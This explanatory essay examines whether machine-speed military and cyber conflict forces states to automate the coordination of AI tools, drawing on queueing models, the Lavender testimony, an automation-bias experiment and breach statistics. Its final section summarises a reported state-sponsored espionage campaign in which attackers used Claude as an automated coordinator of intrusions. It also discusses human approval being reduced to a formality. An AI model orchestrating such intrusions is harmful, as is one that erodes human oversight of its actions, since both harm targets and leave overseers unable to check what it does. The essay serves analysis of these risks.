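# Machine-speed conflict and the pressure to automate the coordination of AI tools

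## What does the argument from machine-speed conflict claim?

The argument from machine-speed conflict claims that military rivalry pushes states to automate the coordination of their AI tools. A state might prefer to own many separate AI systems, each good at one thing, and have people combine their work. According to the argument, the state can't keep doing this in a fight with a rival whose systems combine their work automatically, because the rival will act first. The state would then have to automate the combining too, and the software that does this is the kind of broad, self-directing AI it had avoided building. The argument concerns attacks on computer networks, electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving an enemy's radio and radar while protecting one's own) and military operations in which minutes or seconds matter.

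Suppose a ministry defends its network with four AI systems: an intrusion detector, a flaw finder that searches software for weaknesses, a patch writer, and an isolator that can cut a machine off from the network. At two in the morning, the detector flags a server for sending data to an unusual destination. The analyst on duty reads the alert, decides it is probably real, and gives the flaw finder a list of the server's software. A few minutes later, she has a likely flaw and passes it to the patch writer. Meanwhile, she has to decide whether to cut the server off, which would stop the intruder but also the fuel deliveries the server schedules. All four systems work quickly, but nothing passes from one to the next until she passes it. An article on business AI from Carleton University calls people in her position the "operational middleware layer" between systems.

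### Tools, coordinators and agents

Each of the ministry's four systems is a tool, an AI system that does one bounded kind of task on request and takes no further steps on its own. Together they form a tool portfolio. The analyst handles coordination, which means deciding which tool does what, in what order, using which outputs, and when to act on the result. She has to finish within the response window, the time between the first sign of a threat or opportunity and the moment when acting no longer helps. She may well finish in time if the intruder needs forty minutes to copy the database, but she will not if the intrusion happens at machine speed, a pace of action and reaction too fast for a person to judge each step.

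An automated coordinator is software that takes over her part, and it can be very simple. A page of fixed rules would count ("if the detector is more than 95% sure and the server is not on the protected list, isolate it, then run the flaw finder"). So would a language model that reads the alert, draws up a plan and calls the tools. A general agent is a system that pursues an assigned goal across many kinds of task by choosing its own steps and acting on them. The defence industry's current term "agentic AI" means nearly the same thing. *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, a column by Joey Gagnard on the national-security site The Cipher Brief, uses the term for systems that analyse a commander's intent, work out the subordinate tasks, and carry out a sequence of actions across several platforms without human prompting. Much of the dispute is about where a useful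 coordinator has to fall between a page of rules and a general agent.

The terms for the human's role are familiar from the debate over autonomous weapons. When a person is in the loop, the system acts only after someone approves each action. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a similar 2012 definition from Human Rights Watch, which covers robots that can use force only on a human command. A person on the loop supervises the system and can stop it, but does not approve its actions beforehand. When people are out of the loop, nobody approves the system's actions or supervises it. *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief article on the front line in Ukraine, describes the same spectrum. Commanders can also pre-delegate, which means authorizing a machine or a subordinate in advance to take specified actions under specified conditions.

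These labels describe who approves an action, not who coordinates the tools. The ministry's analyst does both, but software could pass the work from detector to patch writer and still wait for her approval before cutting off the server. The labels also don't specify how much the person contributes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an overseer's presence does not make the oversight reliable.

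### The five premises

In full, the argument runs like this:

1. The side that completes its cycle of seeing, deciding and acting sooner wins.
2. As tools get faster, the person who coordinates them becomes the slowest step in the cycle.
3. Some rival will hand that step to software.
4. A state cannot afford to lag behind such a rival, so it will do the same.
5. Software that coordinates a broad portfolio of tools is a general agent.

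Therefore a state that faces machine-speed conflict will end up with a general agent, even if it set out to own nothing but tools.

The argument that faster cycles win holds only if the time saved makes the difference between acting inside the response window and acting too late. A defender who already beats the intruder by half an hour gains little from beating him by thirty-nine minutes. The quick decision also has to be about as good as the slow one. If the alert was false, isolating the server within 200 milliseconds only makes a needless halt in fuel deliveries start sooner.

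The premise that the human coordinator is the slowest step holds only if her reading and deciding make up most of the delay and cannot easily be shortened. In a ministry that tests every patch for a day before installing it, the ten minutes an analyst spends reading and deciding hardly matter.

The argument relies on a prediction that some adversary will be both willing to give up the human check and able to build a coordinator that works. Ability matters because nobody would need to match a rival whose software keeps cutting off its own healthy servers.

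The argument also claims that a state must keep pace with its rivals. This is true only if losing exchanges to a faster opponent is worse than the accidents and escalation that automation brings, and if the state has no alternative, such as sturdier networks or a deal with the rival. Gagnard, who is enthusiastic about agentic AI, warns in his Cipher Brief column that once each side's AI is responding to the other's, diplomats would have milliseconds to calm a crisis instead of hours. He wants a treaty under which states verify that humans remain on the loop. If states could be held to such a treaty, neither side would have to match a fully automated opponent.

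The claim that a broad coordinator is a general agent is about software, and facts about war can't settle it. The claim holds only if the range of tools is so wide, and the situations so varied, that no fixed set of rules could direct the tools and the coordinator has to work out its own steps.

The claims about speed and rivalry could all be true even if the claim that states must build general agents is false. Automated air defence is an example. An incoming missile can leave a crew too little time to deliberate, and a fleet that insisted on deliberating could lose ships to one that did not. But *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, in War on the Rocks, points out that air-defence systems complete engagements without human intervention only within narrow limits, using parameters that a human set in advance. These systems are not general agents. *Losing the Loop*, from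 INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, has a scale of autonomy that separates the two. At one level, a system selects and executes actions within defined mission sets. At the level above, it directs itself across complex environments. If coordinators limited to defined missions can keep pace, machine-speed conflict forces states to automate a good deal but not to build general agents. Whether such coordinators would stay limited as the portfolio of AI tools grows is in dispute.

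### From dogfights to hyperwar

The belief that faster cycles win goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who in the early 1970s described combat as an OODA loop, in which each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts. He began with the jet dogfights of the Korean War. According to the defence news site Breaking Defense's account of his work, the planes' raw performance mattered less than how easily a pilot could see what was happening and adjust, which often depended on quirks of cockpit design.

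The faster side's advantage grows with each round. By the time the slower side has completed its decision loop, the faster side has changed the situation, and the slower side's action no longer fits it. The slower side then starts the next round with a worse picture than before. Eventually its commanders are ordering units that the enemy has already destroyed to reinforce positions it has already overrun.

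Breaking Defense offers France in 1940 as the classic example. The French had more tanks, and most were better armed, but German commanders decided faster because they had a more flexible doctrine and put radios in every vehicle they could. This is good evidence that deciding faster helps, but it is rather poor evidence for automation because the Germans still had a person at every step.

Boyd's loop also includes orientation, the step of making sense of what one sees, which speed alone does not improve. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, starts from Boyd's emphasis on this step and argues that AI cannot reliably replace people in understanding the strategic environment. Johnson thinks human involvement in these judgments becomes more important as AI spreads through the armed forces. The argument from machine-speed conflict could still hold for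 patching and missile defence, where the situation is comparatively simple, but it is much weaker for strategy. The aviation historian Michael Hankins is more critical of the loop itself, which he finds so vague that its defenders and attackers can each see in it what they want.

In 2017, the argument moved beyond speeding up human decisions to removing most of them. That year John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, published an article called "On Hyperwar". American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes their definition: a conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the OODA loop, so each cycle takes next to no time. Coordination was part of the idea from the start. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) lists "concurrency of action/perfect coordination"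 among the changes that Allen and Husain expected.

Husain was more careful in the interview that C4ISRNET printed with its report. He said that commanders would still supply intent, that people would decide whether to start hostilities, and that pulling a trigger might need a human for the foreseeable future. He warned that giving up too much human control too soon would compromise transparency and safety, but that keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to an enemy with faster decision loops. Husain, who ran a company that sold AI, also urged the US government to fund it broadly. In *AI Will Change War* (2021), Allen and Husain still predicted that automation would minimise human control over most decisions, and they called for safer and more explainable systems.

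A Chinese version of the argument reached English readers in November 2017 through *Battlefield Singularity*, a report by Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Kania (2017) wrote that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point past which the human mind could no longer keep up with the tempo of combat. Commanders would then move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. American writers often take this as a sign of what China intends, and Kania did think the PLA might be less averse than the US military to taking humans out of the loop. But she also cautioned that the PLA had no formal AI strategy at the time and probably no single view, and she described a command culture of centralised authority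 and reluctance to delegate. Officers who distrust their subordinates may welcome software that bypasses them, or they may distrust the software too.

Kania explains in a footnote that she uses "AI" to mean narrow AI, which handles particular tasks, along with related techniques such as robotic swarms. The singularity she describes is a matter of tempo, and narrow systems could bring it about without general agents.

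The best-known illustration of the idea comes from Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who gave it while directing the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In remarks reported by Breaking Defense, he said that in 1914 men who had ridden in trains and talked on telephones still charged machine guns with lances. He feared that a staff using traditional planning against an opponent with AI would be doing the same. Groen had an interest in promoting AI, since his office existed to spread it through the US military, but he also had decades of experience as a Marine intelligence officer. He complained specifically that intelligence, fires, manoeuvre and logistics were each run separately and by hand, and that the commander got slides made the day before. Much of that delay is coordination in the sense the ministry's analyst meant, but Groen wanted to automate the slow staff work that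 comes before a decision. According to the same report, the US military saw AI in that role, with people still making the decisions.

### The Cipher Brief essay of 2026

In May 2026, The Cipher Brief ran an opinion essay that goes further than Groen did. It starts from the fact that AI tools already sort alerts for analysts and draft courses of action (worked-out options for using given forces against a given problem). These tools can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing. But a person still makes the decision, so the whole cycle stays at human speed, and an adversary who let the machine decide as well would be orders of magnitude faster.

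Unlike hyperwar, which had no such limit, the argument covers only decisions in which the difference in speed between offence and defence is becoming the determining factor. On this view, people should go on deciding in most defence work, including planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel.

The essay starts with cyber conflict because the question is easier there. A mistake compromises a network rather than destroying a building, and cyber effects put fewer lives at stake than a missile strike. Competition is also forcing decisions in cyber that people debating lethal weapons have so far been able to put off. Tools have begun to write patches for the flaws they find, but they then wait for a human reviewer. Meanwhile, attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws sooner every year, according to an industry tracker cited in the essay. The essay also cites Anthropic's Mythos model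 as a sign that software can now complete the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, with little or no human input.

This is decent evidence that a machine can complete the loop without a human check, but weaker evidence that a rival state has let one do so. The Cipher Brief essay opens by stating without qualification that adversaries are moving toward machine speed faster than the United States. However, the AI systems it offers as proof come from Anthropic and Google, both American companies, and it gives no case of a rival state that has dropped its human check. A few paragraphs later, it says only that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling".

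Much of the essay examines what the human in the loop actually does. Redoing the machine's work cancels most of the gain in speed, but a reviewer who doesn't redo it adds little safety. The author cites press reports that Israeli operators under pressure approved target lists from a system called Lavender that they could not meaningfully verify. In a second example, which doesn't involve AI, Microsoft hired American "digital escorts" to enter code changes for more skilled engineers in China, often without understanding what they were entering. Such review takes time without protecting anyone. The author would not always remove the reviewer, though. One remedy is to slow the system or narrow its scope until people can properly review its work. The other is to admit that the decision is autonomous and design the controls accordingly, with different rules depending on whether people can reverse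 and contain an action.

The Cipher Brief publishes such essays as the opinions of national-security professionals, and this one is advocacy. The author says that companies building autonomous defence systems do essential work and that the United States and its allies need that work to continue. But the author would also shift more of the blame for errors onto developers, alongside the commanders and policymakers who approve a system.

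Even if every claim in the essay is right, together they do not justify a general agent. The author would automate particular decisions, sorted by how much harm a mistake could do. The ministry could follow that advice with a page of rules and a carefully worded grant of authority in advance. Under those rules, software would isolate any server outside the protected list and restore it on request, but would wake the analyst for the server that schedules the fuel.

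## Why do faster tools make the human coordinator the slowest step?

When the tools around a person speed up, she becomes the slowest step even though her own pace hasn't changed. The ministry's analyst needs the same few minutes to read an alert whether the preceding software step took an hour or a second. Three calculations show how much those minutes matter as the tools get faster, and when that delay means losing the exchange. All three are illustrations with round and partly invented numbers, and none describes a real headquarters.

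### The approver's share of the cycle

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share, so the rest of the job soon limits the whole. The formula that grew out of his argument, Amdahl's law, applies to any steps that follow one another:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original cycle that software takes over, and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

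Suppose that a staff plans an operation in 16 minutes and a commander approves the plan in 4. Software then cuts the planning to 8 seconds. (The planning times come from US Air Force trials, but the approval time is invented.) Planning is now 120 times faster, but the whole cycle is only about 4.8 times faster, because it has fallen from 20 minutes to 4 minutes and 8 seconds. Approval now takes up 97% of the cycle, up from 20%.

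Better planning software can barely speed up the cycle any further. Even if planning took no time, the cycle would be only 5 times as fast as the original. Dropping the commander's approval would cut the cycle to 8 seconds, making it 31 times as fast as it is with approval. Before the software arrived, dropping approval would have made the cycle only 1.25 times as fast. The approval takes four minutes in both cases, but the incentive to drop it is now much stronger.

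Those four minutes may include much besides judgement. Perhaps the commander spends three of them opening the plan, finding the right map and passing the order to the next system. Software could do all that, leaving only the minute he spends deciding. The cycle would then take 68 seconds, which is almost 18 times faster than the original, and a person would still approve every plan.

NATO Allied Command Transformation, which prepares the alliance's forces for future wars, attributes much of the delay to this kind of handover. It calls "information-to-decision latency" the greatest vulnerability on today's battlefield and blames manual, "siloed" processes. Its ranking of vulnerabilities deserves some caution because it is promoting its own project to fix the problem by linking the allies' national systems through AI. Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026) argue that AI's true strength lies in supporting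 human decisions, not replacing them. They make this case in *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a white paper for commanders from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre that does not represent NATO policy. Commanders could follow this advice and still speed up a great deal if handovers, rather than judgement, take most of the time.

Amdahl's law also applies to steps that software cannot speed up. If an aircraft needs 40 minutes to reach the target, faster tools cut the full cycle from 60 minutes to about 44. The flight is then the slowest step, and approval takes only 9% of the remaining time.

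### The queue in front of the approver

So far the commander has had one plan to approve at a time, but faster tools also give the commander more plans to approve. A staff that needs 16 minutes for a plan produces fewer than four an hour, while software that needs 8 seconds could produce 450.

An approver who needs an average of three minutes per decision can handle 20 an hour. If decisions arrive at random and vary in how long they take, and she handles them in order, they form what queueing theorists call an M/M/1 queue. The average time from a decision's arrival to its completion, in hours, is then 1 / (capacity − arrivals), with both rates per hour. At 15 arrivals an hour, that is 1 / (20 − 15) of an hour, or 12 minutes.

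| Decisions arriving per hour | Average time until decided | Share that take over 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 0.1% |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 4% |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 26% |
| 19 | 60 minutes | 51% |
| 20 or more | no limit | rises towards 100% |

Going from 15 alerts an hour to 19 adds about a quarter to the coordinator's work but makes the delay five times as long. At 15 an hour she is idle a quarter of the time, but she cannot use an idle minute at 2:10 to handle four alerts that arrive together at 2:30. As she nears her capacity, she has fewer gaps in which to catch up. At 20 an hour she never reliably catches up, and the backlog grows without limit.

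When 19 plans arrive an hour, adding a second approver who can take any decision in the queue would cut the average time to a decision from an hour to just under 4 minutes. One extra approver is enough when the queue is slightly too long for one person. But software that produced 450 plans an hour would need at least 23 approvers, and someone would have to keep their decisions consistent.

The formula leaves out some things that matter in a real operations room. A sensible approver takes urgent alerts first, which shortens their wait. But an attacker can send alerts in bursts, perhaps with false alarms mixed in, and bursts lengthen the queue. After an hour's wait, an approval may also concern a situation that no longer exists.

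### When the delay loses the exchange

Every sequence has a slowest step, and a human in that position causes failure only when the total delay exceeds the time available to respond. Even then, removing the person helps only if the remaining steps fit within that time.

The planning cycle is the third example. If the window is ten minutes, the original 20-minute cycle is too slow, but the new one takes 4 minutes and 8 seconds, so the faster tools leave time for the commander's approval. If the window is one minute, the new cycle fails because of the approval, since the software alone would need only 8 seconds. If the window is five seconds, the cycle fails with or without the commander, and only a response prepared in advance would arrive in time.

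The ministry's intruder needed forty minutes to copy the database. According to the queueing formula, the analyst, who spends three minutes on each alert, would be too late in about one case in 28 if she received 15 alerts an hour, and in just over half of cases if she received 19. Whether a human step is fast enough therefore depends partly on staffing and on how many decisions the tools send her.

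### What overloaded approvers do

All these figures depend on the analyst still spending three minutes on each alert, which she probably won't do with forty alerts on her screen. *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an essay by Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, that had appeared by December 2024, describes what people in her position are likely to do. The title refers to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt moves too fast for them, they stuff chocolates into their mouths, pockets and hats. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolate has got past them and orders the belt to go faster.

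Hill and Gerras expect something similar from officers who must approve decisions at the pace of AI. They could ask for help, but in a heavy attack everyone else is busy too. They could give up, but military culture hardly permits that. Hill and Gerras think they will more likely improvise by bundling decisions, deferring to the machine or altering its settings. In each case the officer clears the backlog by letting software do part of the coordination.

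An officer can bundle many small recommendations and approve them as one decision. The ministry's analyst might stop ruling on each server and instead approve a package called "contain this intrusion", which covers ten servers. If she still takes three minutes per decision, she now gets through 200 servers an hour. But the software has chosen which servers to isolate, in what order, and which patches to apply. She has moved from being in the loop to being on it, as Hill and Gerras point out, though the ministry may still describe her as in the loop.

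When the analyst defers to the detector, she still decides on each alert separately but no longer scrutinizes it. She sees that the detector recommends isolation, skips the prescribed checks and clicks "approve". At ten seconds an alert, she can handle 360 an hour, but the detector the ministry bought to inform her decisions now makes them.

Altering the settings has the largest effect, because the settings determine what reaches a person at all. Hill and Gerras list settings for the urgency of decisions, the time allowed for an answer, the amount of information on the screen, and the kinds of decision the system may take alone. Suppose the ministry lets its software isolate a server without approval when the detector's confidence is at least 95%. The analyst, an hour behind, lowers the threshold to 85% without permission. Her queue shrinks at once, but the new setting remains after the emergency,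 so tomorrow the software will still act alone on cases she would have time to review. In a system with many linked parts, the change can also disrupt actions she isn't responsible for. Hill and Gerras cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on "normal accidents", in which small errors spread through complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another.

No minister or general has to order these shortcuts. An officer uses one to get through a bad night, and after enough bad nights it becomes routine. Her superiors see an empty queue, conclude that she is coping, and send her more work.

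The mechanism is plausible, but Hill and Gerras offer little evidence of how often it operates. They reason from psychology, with a sitcom and some testimony from Gaza as illustrations. They also say that weapons that kill without human intervention are probably inevitable, which doesn't follow from the mechanism alone. The officers they describe cannot slow the flow of decisions, but where the officers' own side controls that flow, it can send them fewer decisions or give them colleagues. INSS draws a different lesson from passive oversight, arguing that risk rises when human engagement weakens and that greater autonomy does not raise it by itself. A commander who accepts that view would worry more about people approving decisions without really considering them than about what the software may do alone.

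### The testimony about Lavender

The testimony that Hill and Gerras quote comes from *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him how they had used AI to produce targets in Gaza. They said the Lavender system rated almost everyone in the territory from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In earlier wars, before the army killed someone in his home, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that he was a senior militant, find his address and establish when he was there. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended such strikes to every member of Hamas's military wing. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

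About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the reasons or the raw intelligence. A senior officer, identified in the investigation as B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". An assessment of the likely harm to civilians still had to follow. But B.'s check could not catch cases where the system had marked the wrong man, for instance because a militant had given his phone to his son.

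The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it does not list people the army may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. An IDF spokesman quoted by UPI (2024) said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target.

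The military's directives and the officers' testimony could both be accurate, since the directives set out what analysts must do and the officers described what they did. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, concedes that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems, but concludes from the available evidence that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, are more sceptical of the first reports. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they think it likely that the claim that operators had only seconds was wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

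If the officers are right, Lavender is good evidence that human approval can become a formality. It is weaker evidence for the drift that Hill and Gerras describe, because the officers say that the army authorised the shortcut rather than that they improvised it. By B.'s account, pressure from his superiors set the pace, not an enemy's speed. He said that they shouted for more targets, and that on days without enough of them, the settings were changed to lengthen the queue and the army attacked people with lower ratings.

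The length of that queue was also a choice. Checking 37,000 names for three minutes each would take 1,850 hours, which 25 officers on ten-hour shifts could finish in just over a week. If a proper check took two hours, the same officers would need almost ten months. An army that insists on careful checks therefore has to accept a shorter list. One officer who defended the system thought careful checks were worth the time only for senior commanders.

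### An experiment with West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues' experiment bears more directly on whether soldiers tend to defer when nobody tells them to. It measures automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject such advice even when it is good. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point completed a survey that members of the public in nine countries had taken in 2022. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

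Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by looking at the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. They gave an answer in each round, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, with a note on whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their first answer.

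The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, and attitudes to and experience of AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, but whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to them.

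Both groups seem to have erred far more often in the other direction, by rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did this in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which is not a significant difference. These figures may overstate the aversion. Kahn and colleagues describe the comparison as covering advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials are about as many as one would expect from all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in roughly 44%). If so, a cadet who was right from the start, and whom the AI agreed with, would count as having rejected its advice by not switching. Kahn and colleagues also caution that they cannot tell distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

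Even so, the low rate of misplaced trust counts against the claim that officers simply defer to machines. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the cadets' result, though they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who can identify the aircraft needs less advice. The cadets still did better in the estimates that adjust for practice scores.

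The experiment is less informative about overload. Each cadet judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, with no backlog and no superior demanding more. The AI also had no record of success that might have made the cadets complacent. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues review found more misplaced trust in automation that was consistently accurate than in automation whose accuracy varied, and B. said that he and his colleagues stopped checking Lavender's choices once it seemed to be right most of the time. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish an individual's bias from an organisation's orders. If procedures require soldiers to trust a system more than it deserves, good training will not stop the errors. The officers described something close to this with Lavender.

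The cadets also had to commit to a judgment before they saw the advice, whereas the officers who used Lavender started with a name the machine had already marked. The ministry could follow the cadets' procedure by having its analyst judge the server's traffic before her screen shows the detector's result. That would probably take her longer than accepting the result. If it took four minutes instead of three, she could handle only 15 alerts an hour, and a night at that rate would already be too much for her alone.

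## How much of cyber conflict now moves faster than people can coordinate?

Some parts of cyber conflict already move too fast for people to coordinate, but fewer than the security industry's headline figures suggest. An intruder who has taken over one machine can reach others within minutes, and occasionally within seconds. But defenders usually take days or months to notice an intruder or patch the flaw he used, so waiting a few minutes for a person's approval matters much less at those stages.

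### How long each stage takes

Most of the current figures come from cybersecurity companies, which gain when customers feel rushed. CrowdStrike (2026) sells software that monitors clients' computers for attacks. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of breach investigations that Mandiant, a Google company, carried out in 2025. Neither company's clients are a random sample of victims. Security researchers also maintain the Zero Day Clock, a free public tracker, and its *Methodology* describes how they calculate the figures. SecurityWeek reports patching times that the telecoms company Verizon published in its annual study of breaches.

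| Stage | What the figure measures | Figure for 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to exploitation | From a flaw's entry in the main public catalogue to the first confirmed attack | Median 0 days, mean 21 days | Zero Day Clock |
| Patching | Time until an organisation has fully patched a flaw | Median 43 days | SecurityWeek |
| Hand-off | From one criminal group's break-in to a second group's access | Median 22 seconds | Mandiant |
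| Breakout | From a criminal's first access to his spread to other machines | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Dwell time | From break-in to discovery | Median 14 days, 122 for espionage | Mandiant |

These figures can't be combined to describe a typical intrusion because each covers a different set of cases. Not all of them measure how long defenders have to respond.

### Flaws and patches

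The Zero Day Clock shows the sharpest drop in the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. Among flaws that attackers are known to have used, the median gap was 771 days for those from 2018, about five days for those from 2023, and zero for those from 2025. The Cipher Brief essay repeats the tracker's projection that the mean gap will fall to one minute by 2028.

The trend is probably real but exaggerated. The tracker takes its exploitation dates largely from lists of flaws that attackers are known to use, and the US government's list began only in November 2021. A flaw that attackers used within a week in 2018 could therefore have a recorded exploitation date years later. The maintainers fill some gaps with dates from another database, but jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) argues that the early years remain badly skewed. Its author works on a rival commercial database,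 which counts 89 flaws exploited before disclosure in 2024, compared with the tracker's 320.

The latest figures have the opposite problem. The maintainers last audited their numbers on 11 May 2026. By then attackers had had about eight years to exploit a flaw from 2018, but only about four months to exploit one from 2026. The 2026 mean of 2.4 days, based on 44 cases, must be too low because it leaves out any flaw from that year that attackers first use in 2027. The tracker also covers only flaws that attackers have used, roughly 1.5% of those published.

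Other counts show the same trend. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, the security firm VulnCheck found that almost 30% of the flaws first exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they entered the public catalogue, up from 24% a year earlier. The Zero Day Clock's figure for flaws from 2025 is higher, at 54%, partly because VulnCheck also counts older flaws that were first exploited that year. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings, Kutscher (2026) puts the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before a patch existed.

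A negative gap is bad for defenders, but it is a weak reason to speed up approval, because the ministry's reviewer has nothing to approve until someone has written a patch. Once the patch exists, organisations take a median of 43 days to install it everywhere, up from 32 the year before. Ten minutes of review is about 1/6,000 of that time. Verizon also found that organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as under attack, down from 38%.

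Software can already write patches far faster than this. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

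That is a considerable achievement in automated coordination, since each system had to decide what to examine, confirm the flaw, write the repair and test it. But cutting 45 minutes to zero would barely shorten a 43-day patching cycle, because an organisation still has to find every affected machine, check that the patch doesn't break anything it depends on, and schedule the interruption. Software could do more of that work too, but little of it involves a person deciding whether to approve a patch, the step the Cipher Brief essay blames.

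### From first access to spread

The case for automation is much stronger once an intruder is inside a network. CrowdStrike found that criminal groups' average breakout was 65% faster in 2025 than in 2024, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes of first access.

Whether an analyst can act within such windows depends on her queue. Suppose, as before, that she needs an average of three minutes per alert. With 10 alerts an hour, she would take longer than 29 minutes in fewer than 1% of cases. With 15 an hour, she would be too late in 9% of cases, and with 18, in 38%. A ministry could fix these delays by adding a second analyst. If the intruder needs only four minutes, she would be too late about half the time even with 10 alerts an hour, and against the fastest breakout, at 27 seconds, she would almost never be in time. These figures overstate her chances, because CrowdStrike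 starts timing when the intruder gets in, and she can start only when the detector raises an alert.

Mandiant's 22-second hand-off is weaker evidence than it looks, because the drop from more than eight hours in 2022 comes mainly from a change in how criminals do business. Groups that specialise in breaking in used to sell their access on underground markets, and finding a buyer took time. Now they often work directly with a partner and install the partner's software during the first break-in. The partner can then use it at any time, so defenders may have hours before any harm is done, but they can't count on it. Mandiant advises treating minor alerts as urgent and cleaning the first machine before the partner starts work.

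CrowdStrike attributes the faster attacks to AI. Mandiant has seen attackers use AI for research, for deceiving victims and inside networks they have entered, but it doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. It traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 major incidents, also finds attackers moving faster but attributes most breaches to preventable gaps in visibility and security controls. Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks both promote AI for defence, so they had no obvious reason to play down the AI threat.

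### Intruders nobody has noticed

While criminals sped up, the median time to discover an intrusion rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes this to the number of spies and undercover North Korean IT workers, who want to stay inside for as long as possible. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, an espionage backdoor, went undiscovered for an average of 393 days. The intruders hid on network equipment that ordinary security software doesn't monitor, and many victims couldn't work out how the intruders got in because organisations typically keep logs for only 90 days.

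These cases matter more for a conflict between states than the 29-minute average does, since that average describes criminals who want to be paid quickly. A coordinator that acts within a second of an alert doesn't help when there is no alert. In 34% of Mandiant's cases an outsider told the victim about the intrusion, and in another 14% the attackers did. Better detection would help these victims, and AI may provide it, but that would improve one tool in the portfolio rather than the hand-over between tools, which happens after detection.

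### A state-sponsored campaign with an automated coordinator

The Cipher Brief essay named no rival state that had handed its decisions to software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the closest documented case. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to break into organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsors it. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

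The attackers had built software to coordinate their attacks automatically. Most of their hacking tools were standard and available to anyone, and they focused their own development on connecting them. After a human operator named a target, the software split the job into small tasks, gave them to copies of Claude, collected the results and moved from one phase to the next, sometimes over several days. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

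Anthropic says people still made the main decisions, at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. They approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further in, and the final choice of what to steal. Finding and exploiting a flaw typically took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes, according to Anthropic. Extracting a database typically took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

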